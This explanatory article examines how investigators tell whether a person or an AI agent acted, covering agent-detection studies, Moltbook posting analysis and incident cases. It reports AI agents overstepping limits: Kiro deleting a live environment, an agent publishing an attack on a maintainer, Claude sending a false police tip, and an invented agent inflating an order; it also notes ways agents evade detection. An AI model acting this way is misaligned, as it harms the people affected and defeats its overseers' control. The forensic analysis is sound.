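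A process record, such as the transcripts that Git AI keeps, can show much more about origin, including which lines the model produced, what the person asked for, and sometimes who proposed an idea and who rejected it. But it covers only the tools that keep records, so it would miss an answer that Nina got from a chatbot on her phone and typed in. If the record is on her own computer, she may also be able to edit it. Transcripts can contain passwords, customers' data or half-formed ideas that a researcher doesn't want competitors to read, so projects that accept code from strangers can hardly require them from everyone. A company can more easily require them from its own staff, and can combine them with records the contributor doesn't control, such as GitHub's log of its own agent's actions.

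Of these, only an explanation shows whether the person understands the work now. It is weak evidence that they understood it when they submitted it, because people can learn a proof afterward. Checking an explanation also takes an expert's time for every author, while software can check a label or search a transcript in seconds.

For a purchasing system, process records would probably help the employer most, since it may need to trace every change a faulty model made. A committee hiring a mathematician should care more about explanation, and should ask for it live. Ten minutes of unexpected questions would reveal more than a rehearsed 25-minute talk, and a conference could reserve this questioning for papers it was about to accept. Software maintainers already ask contributors why a change is necessary, but usually in writing, so a contributor can paste the question into a model and send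 back its answer.

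## Inferring from behaviour whether a person or an agent acted

Most of the evidence described so far exists because somebody chose to create it, for example by labelling a commit or giving an agent its own account. A website may have no such evidence about an ordinary-looking visit, but it can still observe how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and when they act. Researchers have used such clues to find agents among people and to find people behind accounts that supposedly belong to agents.

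Websites wouldn't need to guess if every agent signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, using a private key that only its operator holds, but signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that don't take part: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Those that do can choose which requests to sign. So although a valid signature is good evidence of an agent, a missing one is weak evidence of a person, and someone using an agent for fraud has a strong reason not to sign. Network data may not help either, because many agents run in an ordinary browser, and those on a user's own computer connect from the user's home or office like any other visitor.

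### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test website with a script that recorded typing, scrolling and pointer events. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each session. The three tasks were booking a flight through a long form, finding three cheap keyboards and adding them to a shopping cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary.

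The seven agents were Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each completed 1,000 trials, divided about equally among the tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 sessions.

The researchers then trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people, and tested it on the 20% of sessions they had held back. They scored it with F1, which for an agent such as Comet combines the share of sessions labelled "Comet" that came from Comet and the share of Comet's sessions that received that label. A perfect score is 1.

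Browser features, such as screen size and installed fonts, gave an F1 score of about 0.82. Behaviour alone gave 0.9994, and the two together gave 1.

The browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. No student's browser matched an agent's, but the students used their own machines. An agent running in Alice's browser would presumably have much the same browser features as Alice.

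Typing was much more distinctive:

| Who or what typed | Average time between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

The students' timing also varied far more, and they often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent did so with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

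When agents scrolled, the page moved in jumps. Some went straight to the item they wanted, probably because they had read the page's code, while others moved down in short bursts, as an agent working from screenshots would need to. The students scrolled continuously and, in most comparisons, for longer and farther. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with higher averages than the students on both measures. The agents' pointers appeared where the agents clicked, without travelling across the page.

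Pointer movement would be the most useful of these clues for order 4471, because approving it takes one click and no typing. If the purchasing system had recorded a pointer travelling to the "approve" button, that would suggest a person using a mouse. But the classifier's accuracy levelled off only after about three minutes of behaviour, or about one minute when it could also use browser features, and a four-second approval would be over long before then.

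#### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also sent the seven agents back to the site after switching on both AI-blocking controls in the free version of Cloudflare's bot management, a defence that websites already use. Six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus had identified itself. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven.

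The comparison favoured the researchers' classifier, which had been trained on the same agents doing the same tasks on the same website, whereas Cloudflare's free product has to work on millions of sites. The test also left out Cloudflare's paid services. Still, it shows that a website owner who switches on "Block AI Bots" shouldn't assume that the remaining visitors are people. It also suggests that Amazon, which complained in the Comet dispute that it couldn't distinguish Comet from a customer, might have been able to do so with a script that recorded behaviour on the page.

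#### How far the result extends

The near-perfect scores depend on the classifier having seen each task before. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser features raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of that gain may come from the classifier recognising the researchers' test machines, since the agents used the same ones for every task.

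The classifier also has to put every visitor into one of its eight groups, so it can't label an unfamiliar agent as unknown. The only people in its data are undergraduates at one university, who probably type faster than most people and are more used to web forms.

Agents will change too. ChatGPT Agent's browser features shifted during the study, apparently because OpenAI had updated the agent. Claude normally fills in a text box without pressing keys, but it switched to keystrokes when the forum task's prompt told agents to type. None of the seven agents seemed to be trying to pass as a person. A developer who wanted an agent to do so could start by adding realistic pauses between keystrokes and moving the pointer along a curve.

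### Which agent, and which model

Two other studies from 2026 tried to identify the software behind an agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers (programs that collect pages by following links). Each agent ran 30 times through seven pages designed to bring out differences. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only two agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, ever clicked it.

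Behaviour alone was enough to tell the six agents and the people apart with 100% accuracy. Network data was much less reliable, because Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT make their connections in almost the same way. All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the network classifier's apparently good results for people may come partly from recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the source of a connection, the F1 score for identifying people from encryption settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

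The two studies don't fully agree about how agents move the pointer. Kang and colleagues describe Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moving it from one click to the next, but Wang and colleagues never saw an agent do this. The teams tested different products, including two different Claude tools, and may have measured movement differently. A website using a rule such as "no pointer path means an agent" could therefore detect one Claude product and miss another.

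In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell from an agent's actions which language model was choosing them. They ran 14 models through the same harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks and keystrokes, on tasks using Wikipedia and Amazon. The classifier's average F1 score was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, and reached 96% for the most recognisable model. Guessing would have scored about 7%. Timing gave the best clues, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

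The classifier performed worse when random delays were added, but it largely recovered once the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Changing the harness reduced its performance more. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness scored between 10% and 21% on another, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored the score to between 74% and 81%. An investigator would therefore need examples of the same model in the same harness, and a company that builds its own harness may not have shared any.

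Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the website already knows its visitor is an agent, and they tested no human traffic. Their method could help narrow down which product approved an order, but it can't show that Alice didn't approve it herself. A malicious website could also use the method to recognise a model and choose an attack known to work on it.

### When a third of the alarms are people

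A detector that is right about 99% of visitors can still wrongly flag many people. Suppose a website has 10,000 sessions in a day, 2% of them by agents. If its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, it will flag 198 agent sessions and 98 human ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| People | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

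People trigger 98 of the 296 alarms, or about one in three. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of people, but there are 49 times as many people as agents. The share of alarms triggered by people would fall to about 4% if agents made up 20% of sessions, and rise to about 83% if they made up 0.2%.

An investigator therefore needs to know how common agents are on the system, as well as how accurate the detector is. An alarm about Alice's account is more likely to be correct at a company where half the staff use purchasing agents than at one that forbids them.

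Even the 1% false-alarm rate in this example may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues' perfect test score rests on only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546 student sessions. Zero false alarms in 109 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because each student contributed several sessions. At 2.7%, the website would flag about 265 people a day, more than the total number of agents.

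#### People who don't use a mouse and keyboard in the usual way

Some people will be mistaken for agents more often than others. Someone who dictates text may enter a whole sentence at once, much like an agent that pastes. A blind person using a screen reader may move through a page with the keyboard and never touch the mouse. Someone using voice control can click a button by saying its name, and the pointer may not move to it. Password managers and browsers that fill in addresses also change a text box without any typing, as Claude did.

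Neither study that included people reports results for users of assistive technology, so they don't show how often a detector would flag such users. There is reason to expect that it would do so often, because an agent and a screen-reader user may use a page through the same interface. AutoGen, one of the agents that Kang and colleagues tested, navigates a page with the accessibility tree, a description of the page's buttons and links that browsers provide for assistive software.

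Checking the same person again wouldn't correct this kind of mistake. If the detector flags Alice because she dictates, it will flag her again tomorrow, and an investigator who sees ten alarms might wrongly treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the website does next. Blocking every flagged visitor would shut out 98 people a day in the example above. Asking for a fresh passkey check or a proof of personhood would do less harm, as long as the person can complete the request with the technology they use. For a disputed approval, an alarm is a good reason to look at the laptop's records, but it isn't enough to conclude that Alice is lying.

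Many sessions will also have no single right label. Alice might log in, read the order and then tell an agent in her browser to finish the form. The studies had either a person or an agent complete each task from start to finish, so their scores don't show whether a classifier could detect when one took over from the other.

### Looking for people behind Moltbook's agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, human actions can be mistaken for AI actions. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, its accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. People may therefore have written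 some of the posts that many took as a sign of what agents do when left alone.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate what agents on Moltbook did on their own from what their owners told them to do. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals to check Moltbook and decide whether to post. According to Li, an agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post right away breaks that pattern.

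Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Here are two invented accounts that each made four posts in twelve hours:

| | Posts at | Gaps in hours | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 00:00, 03:54, 07:54, 12:00 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
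| Account B | 00:00, 01:00, 02:00, 12:00 | 1, 1, 10 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

Both accounts post every four hours on average, but only A seems to post on a timer. Li treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting, a value above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed. Four posts are enough to show the arithmetic, but Li required at least five in the final analysis.

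Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely. So 54.8% is the human-influenced share of the more active accounts, not of all Moltbook agents.

Elsewhere, the paper gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 36.9%. That figure matches an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days instead of fourteen and accepted accounts with only three posts. In that version, 2,877 of 7,807 accounts had a value above 1.0. The paper appears to combine text from both versions. Li acknowledges writing it in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

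### What irregular posting can and can't show

An account that posts at regular intervals may still be publishing a person's words. An owner could write six posts in an evening and schedule them four hours apart, and Li accepts that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat this way. Regular timing shows that a program did the posting, but not who wrote the text or chose the subject.

An account that posts irregularly may still have no person behind it. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, lists ordinary reasons an agent might post off schedule: another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests, or its owner's laptop shut down. It concludes that regular timing can settle whether a person or an agent acted, but irregular timing is only evidence.

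An agent can also wake on schedule and decide not to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and has the same chance p of posting each time. Over many posts, its coefficient of variation will approach the square root of 1 − p. If it posts half the time, the value is about 0.71, which falls in Li's mixed group. If it posts one time in ten, the value is about 0.95, and could easily exceed 1.0 if there are few posts. The agent would count as autonomous only if it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. The method therefore tends to miss agents that are selective about what they post.

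The schedule may have been less stable than the method needs. Li describes a heartbeat of four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days, gives OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes and reports six changes to the site's instructions for agents during those 40 days. An agent that followed each new instruction could look erratic.

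Li hoped that the content of posts would support the evidence from timing. In the ten-day version, accounts with irregular timing did score higher for content such as advertising and exaggerated talk about being an AI. In the longer version, simple checks for such content showed no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different aspects of human influence. That may be right, but the result also removes one of the main reasons to believe that timing measures human influence at all.

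#### The 44-hour shutdown

Li relies most on an unplanned outage that followed the security breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token. (The paper dates the shutdown to both 31 January and 1 February, but only the later date fits 44 hours.) When the site came back on 3 February, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were ones with irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the accounts people were actively running came back first, as one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of human involvement.

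Every agent needed a person to log it in again after the shutdown. An owner who checks the site all day would reconnect an agent sooner than one who had forgotten about it, even if both left the agents to write their own posts. An early return is therefore evidence of an attentive owner. Such owners may well prompt their agents more often, but the shutdown doesn't show that they did. The paper is also inconsistent about this. It acknowledges that regular agents needed their owners to log them in, but elsewhere it describes some activity as having persisted "through autonomous agent interaction alone".

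The shutdown could also have made regular accounts look irregular. For example, an agent that posted exactly every four hours whenever the site was working might have ten gaps of four hours and one of 48. Its average gap would be eight hours and the standard deviation about 13, giving a coefficient of variation of about 1.7. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the shutdown stayed in the data, it would tend to make any agent that posted both before and after it look irregular, but not agents that had only just joined. This could explain at least part of the 87.7%.

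One of Li's checks fits this explanation. When Li repeated the analysis over shorter periods, the share of autonomous accounts ranged from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after the restart. Li attributes the rise partly to newly registered agents. Whatever the cause, a share that changes fivefold within two weeks isn't a reliable estimate of how many accounts had a person behind them.

#### The viral posts

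Li traced six of Moltbook's best-known themes, including Crustafarianism and the talk of consciousness, to the first account that posted about each. Three of those accounts were irregular, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. Li emphasises that none was clearly autonomous.

Chance could easily produce this result with only four classifiable accounts. If 54.8% of accounts are irregular, four picked at random will include at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time. If 15.3% are autonomous, four picked at random will include none of them about half the time. People may still have started these themes. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. This is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on posting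 rhythm.

Timing is more convincing when it links accounts. In the ten-day data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of their activity fell on a single day. Four independent agents would be very unlikely to do that by chance, so one script probably controlled them all. Somebody presumably started the script, but the timing doesn't show whether that person or a model wrote the comments.

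Researchers would need accounts with known histories to test how well irregular posting reveals human involvement. They could run a few hundred agents, prompt half of them by hand at random times, leave the others alone, and count how many the thresholds classify correctly. Li suggests controlled experiments of this kind as future work. Researchers could usefully also include some agents that reply to mentions, and some whose owners write every post in advance and schedule it.

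## Reconstructing who decided after a disputed action

Pointer movements and posting times are rarely the only evidence about a disputed action. The login system, the agent's transcript, the approval screen and the other side's server may each hold a relevant record, and some of those records will disappear within weeks. There doesn't seem to be a standard procedure for putting them together when an AI agent may have been involved. This order of work is one reasonable option:

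1. Preserve the logs. Copy them before anyone restarts the agent, and ask every other party to keep theirs. Include the agent's memory and instruction files, because some agents can rewrite their own.
2. Fix the timeline. Convert every time to UTC, check how far each clock is off, and put the events from all the systems in one list.
3. Identify the program and the credential. Find out what sent the request, and whether its token named a person, an agent or both.
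4. Recover the instructions and standing permissions as they were at the time, including anything the person told the agent in a chat.
5. Examine the approval. Find out what the screen showed and for how long, and what the person opened or changed.
6. List the rival explanations, and for each one name a record that would contradict it.
7. Answer the four questions separately: what produced the input, whose authority the credential carried, who authorised the action and whose judgement settled it. Give a confidence for each answer.

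An investigator examines the instructions before the approval because a standing rule may mean that the system never asked anyone to approve the action. The investigator considers rival explanations late in the process, but should return to the earlier steps if an explanation depends on a record that nobody has collected.

The first step, finding the relevant records, can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Later, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first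 pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other incident as serious.

An investigator should list every place where a record might exist before searching any of them, and then note any the search left out. If a model reads the records, a person should also check a sample of the ones it passed over.

Confidence in an answer should be high if records held by separate parties support it, and low if it depends on one person's word. Most answers fall in between. Agreement between two sides with opposing interests also raises confidence somewhat, even if neither has published its records.

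### The AWS interruption of December 2025

AWS engineers use Kiro, a coding agent made by the company. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system used by AWS customers, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption to the system lasted 13 hours.

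Amazon published a rebuttal, which GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* called unusually pointed. In the statement, reprinted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon described a brief interruption and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to details quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions.

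| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | One customer system, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer in one region, briefly | Yes about the system, but 13 hours is hard to call brief |
| What caused it | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A user had set up access controls wrongly | Yes |
| How many outages | At least two | One; the claim of a second is "entirely false" | Probably not |

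The two explanations of the cause are compatible because they answer different questions. Amazon was talking about the authority that the credential carried, while the newspaper's sources were talking about whose judgement determined the action. Broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything attempted it. AWS's systems would have refused the deletion under narrower permissions, but even with the broad ones, Kiro would have done no harm if it had chosen a smaller repair.

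Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro, and its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget. The Financial Times reported that the outages had led some employees to doubt the push for AI tools, and its sources may have been among them.

Who authorised the deletion is the least clear part. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* reports Amazon's position that the user had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. That defence would make little sense if Kiro hadn't been involved, so it supports the newspaper's account on that point. But a default setting doesn't show what happened in this session. At least three histories fit:

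- Kiro showed the engineer a prompt that mentioned the deletion, and the engineer approved it.
- Kiro showed a command or script whose effects weren't obvious, and the engineer approved that.
- Kiro didn't ask, because someone had switched the prompts off or had earlier allowed commands of this type.

"User error" could describe any of these cases, but the error would be different in each. In the first, the engineer accepted a bad plan, and in the third, nobody looked at the plan.

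Kiro's log of the session would settle this, if it had the engineer's request, the plan, the exact prompt, the answer and the approval setting. AWS's ordinary access log probably wouldn't be enough, since it may list only the engineer. Measurements of the service's availability would show how long the interruption lasted, and the company's list of incidents should show whether there was a second one. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem, which may already draw on some of these records.

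The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. The new requirement suggests Amazon thought a second person might have stopped the deletion. It is weak evidence about what the first person did, since a company might add a reviewer after almost any serious mistake.

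On the public evidence, a program probably made the change using an engineer's access, because the two accounts are compatible on those points. Kiro probably chose the deletion, but that conclusion depends on what four anonymous people said. Confidence about who authorised it should be low.

### The MJ Rathbun case of February 2026

The Kiro dispute began with a record that probably named an engineer. In the MJ Rathbun case, the record named an agent, and nobody knew which person was behind it.

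Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and he closed the proposal. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The code looked AI-generated, and the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common joke among users of the agent software OpenClaw. A person could easily fake such a profile, so it was only weak evidence of an agent.

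#### What the activity data showed

Shambaugh then investigated the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes collecting its GitHub activity with a method sent by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the 1,100-word attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

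The account kept up the same rhythm of activity for 59 hours, which is good evidence that a program was running it. One person could hardly have done that, although several people working in shifts could have.

The evidence is weaker for the attack itself, because most of the 59 hours came afterwards. A person could easily have stayed at a computer for the first eight hours, helped write the post, then gone to bed and left the agent running for the other 51. Shambaugh published the data, so other people can check whether the first eight hours look different from the rest. Even if they look the same, an operator could have typed one sentence, such as "write a post about this maintainer", without changing the pattern of activity.

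Shambaugh accepts that an operator may have directed the attack. He argues that this matters less than many people think, because an agent that anyone can tell to harass a stranger is about as worrying as one that does so unprompted. That may be right for preventing the next attack, but whether an operator directed this one makes a large difference to who is to blame for it.

He also tried to use the time of day, but much of the account's activity was in response to other people. The pattern therefore seemed to reflect when American GitHub users were awake, and it could have badly misled an investigator who used it to guess the operator's time zone.

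The agent's own statements helped even less. In a later comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also claimed that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it. Other reporting also needed care, since Ars Technica had to admit that its article about the case contained AI-generated quotes attributed to Shambaugh.

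#### What the operator said

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it on one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test of whether the claimant controls the account now, but it doesn't show who controlled it during the attack or what instructions the agent had.

Someone came forward anonymously as the operator. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran through OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for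 six days after the attack.

Some of this fits the outside evidence: the account did submit code to open-source projects, and its activity looked like that of an agent left running. The operator's purpose is much harder to check. Even if the aim was to contribute code, the agent's instructions might have included fighting back when maintainers refused. Leaving the agent online for six more days could mean that the operator approved of the post, didn't care, or wasn't paying attention, but none of these would show that the operator had ordered the post.

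Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character and goals. Older versions could show whether the agent had started with aggressive instructions or had written them itself. But if the only copies are on the operator's machine, the operator could edit them before handing them over.

The model providers' records would be better evidence, because the operator can't edit them. An agent normally sends its instructions and recent messages to the model with each request. The provider whose model wrote the attack may therefore have received the agent's instructions at the time, along with any message from the operator that prompted the post. An investigator could use this evidence only if they could identify the provider and the provider had kept the request.

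Without those records, we can be confident that a program ran the account and fairly confident that a model wrote the post. The credential belonged to an account created for the agent, so it didn't identify a named person. To know whether anyone authorised the attack, and whether the idea came from the operator or the model, we still have to rely on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part.

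### The false murder tip of July 2026

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had sent a message to a Philadelphia police website that collects public tips about unsolved murders. The site received it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The message appeared to be from a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

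Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The police hadn't known about it until then. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

| | Police records | Anthropic's records |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender wrote | The full text | The full text |
| What the sender was | Somebody who might be a witness | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
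| Why it wrote | Apparently to help with a murder case | To carry out an example task on a randomly chosen page |
| What it was allowed to do | Nothing | The test's instructions |
| What happened to the tip | It went to spam and never reached investigators | Nothing |

A careful detective might have noticed that something was wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator for anyone to match. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the sender also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. But a prankster or a frightened witness could have written the same message. The site's server may have stored a network address that led to Anthropic or a cloud provider, but that wouldn't have revealed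 Claude's instructions.

Those instructions matter most for deciding who authorised the tip. According to the explanation Hutchinson quotes, Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details, and submitting "anything destructive". It had not barred Claude from submitting forms in general, so it had authorised a test in which Claude might submit one. But apparently nobody had authorised a false statement to the police, and a person would probably have understood "destructive" to include that.

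Another test shows why the recipient can't work this out alone. The Associated Press reports that Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. This clearly breached its instructions, whereas those in the murder-tip test left room for argument. The agencies would have received only a submitted form in either case.

Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", according to Novaknown. This interpretation of the transcript may be right, but the transcript is better evidence of what Claude received and wrote than of why it wrote it. Even if the text was meant as an example, the police had no way of knowing that.

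The sender's records also have limits. They couldn't show whether a detective had spent time looking for an invented suspect. Anthropic needed that information from the police, who said the tip had never reached the centre that checks such information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police also found no sign of a breach of their systems.

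Both sets of records show that the tip arrived and that it came from Anthropic's test, so there is little doubt that a program produced the input. Unusually, Claude needed nobody's credential, because the form was open to the public. Claude probably also made the judgement, since the test ran automatically. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic on that point and on the wording of the instructions. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it gave less detail about these cases than it otherwise would, partly because the affected organisations had asked not to be named.

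The evidence could easily have been lost during the delay. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 60 days, it would never have found the tip. If the police had emptied their spam folder every month, they would also have lost the notification email. Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, according to the police, but told them only after finishing its technical review. An early message asking the police to keep everything from 18 July would have taken little effort, even if the details had to wait.

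### Purchase order 4471

Alice's employer is in a better position than outsiders in any of these cases, because it controls most of the systems involved. Suppose 40 office chairs arrive, nobody knows why the company ordered so many, and Alice says she never agreed to it. The purchasing log contains the usual line:

> alice approved purchase order 4471, 02:14

The investigator gathers the other records and puts them in order. These logs are invented and separate from the earlier examples:

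```
3 March    rule     alice set rule 12: approve restocking orders
                    up to EUR 500, ask about anything above
Tue 20:40  session  alice cut draft order 4471 from 6 chairs to 4
                    (EUR 320, Nordholm Supply)
Wed 01:58  session  alice signed in: passkey, user verified
Wed 02:11  chat     alice to agent: "get the pending orders
                    ready for me"
Wed 02:12  token    subject alice, actor purchasing-agent-7,
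                    may read and edit orders
Wed 02:13  token    agent opened an email from Nordholm Supply
Wed 02:13  token    agent changed order 4471 to 40 chairs
                    and submitted it
Wed 02:14  prompt   "4471, Nordholm Supply, EUR 3,200. Approve?"
                    shown for 0.8 seconds
Wed 02:14  session  pointer moved, then clicked "approve"
                    in alice's browser
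```

The times are in UTC, so it was still evening for Alice in New York. Her laptop's clock was two seconds fast, but this doesn't affect the 0.8 seconds between the prompt and the click, because the same clock timed both.

#### What produced the input

The records show that the AI agent changed the order from 4 chairs to 40: it used a delegated token that named it as the actor.

The click probably came from a person. The agent's token didn't allow it to approve orders, so it would have had to use Alice's browser. The pointer moved before the click, which is more typical of a person with a mouse, although some agents move the pointer too. The investigator checks the laptop for software that could control the browser. If there is none, a program could still have removed itself afterwards, but that seems unlikely.

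Alice is the most likely person to have clicked. Her passkey check was 16 minutes earlier, so it doesn't prove she was still at the laptop. If she says someone else was using it, the investigator would need other evidence, such as a message she sent from it at 02:13.

#### Whose authority the credential carried

The approval came from Alice's own browser session and carried her authority to approve orders. The agent's edit used a token that listed Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. These are the most certain facts in the case, provided that nobody has altered the logs. The employer holds the logs and is in a dispute with Alice, so they would be easier to trust if the employer had been sending digests from a hash chain to an outside party.

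#### Who authorised the order

Rule 12 didn't authorise this order, because €3,200 is above its €500 limit. The original four chairs cost €320, so the rule could have covered them if they counted as restocking. By raising the quantity, the agent turned an order that might have gone through automatically into one that needed Alice's approval.

Her chat message doesn't settle who decided either. "Get the pending orders ready for me" might cover correcting an address or submitting a draft, but reading it as permission to order ten times as many chairs is a stretch. The token allowed the agent to make the edit, but as with Emily's deleted emails, the agent could do more than its user had asked.

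If Alice meant to click "approve", she formally authorised a €3,200 order, whether or not she read the prompt. But 0.8 seconds is short enough that she may have been clicking "next" through the agent's summaries when the prompt appeared with its "approve" button in the same place. The investigator can test this by rebuilding the screens and looking at her previous clicks. If "next" was in the same spot and she had been clicking it about once a second, the approval could well have been an accident. If "approve" was on the other side of the screen, she must have moved the pointer there, so an accident is less likely.

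#### Whose judgement settled it

A person reading 240 words a minute reads about three words in 0.8 seconds, and Alice also had to move the pointer and click in that time. She can't have considered the order on that screen, but she might have decided beforehand, for example if she had spent the afternoon on the quote and was waiting for the prompt.

Alice's edit on Tuesday is better evidence than the 0.8 seconds. She had cut the order from six chairs to four, so she had thought about the quantity and wanted fewer. She may well have decided to buy some chairs from Nordholm Supply at €80 each, but she almost certainly didn't decide to buy 40, unless she changed her mind on Tuesday evening and told the agent somewhere the logs don't cover.

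Before showing Alice the logs, the investigator should ask her how many chairs she thought she was approving. If she answers "four", she may have approved the order without reading it, although she has a reason to say four even if it isn't true. If she says the company needed 40 for a new office, there should be an email or calendar entry about it from before the dispute.

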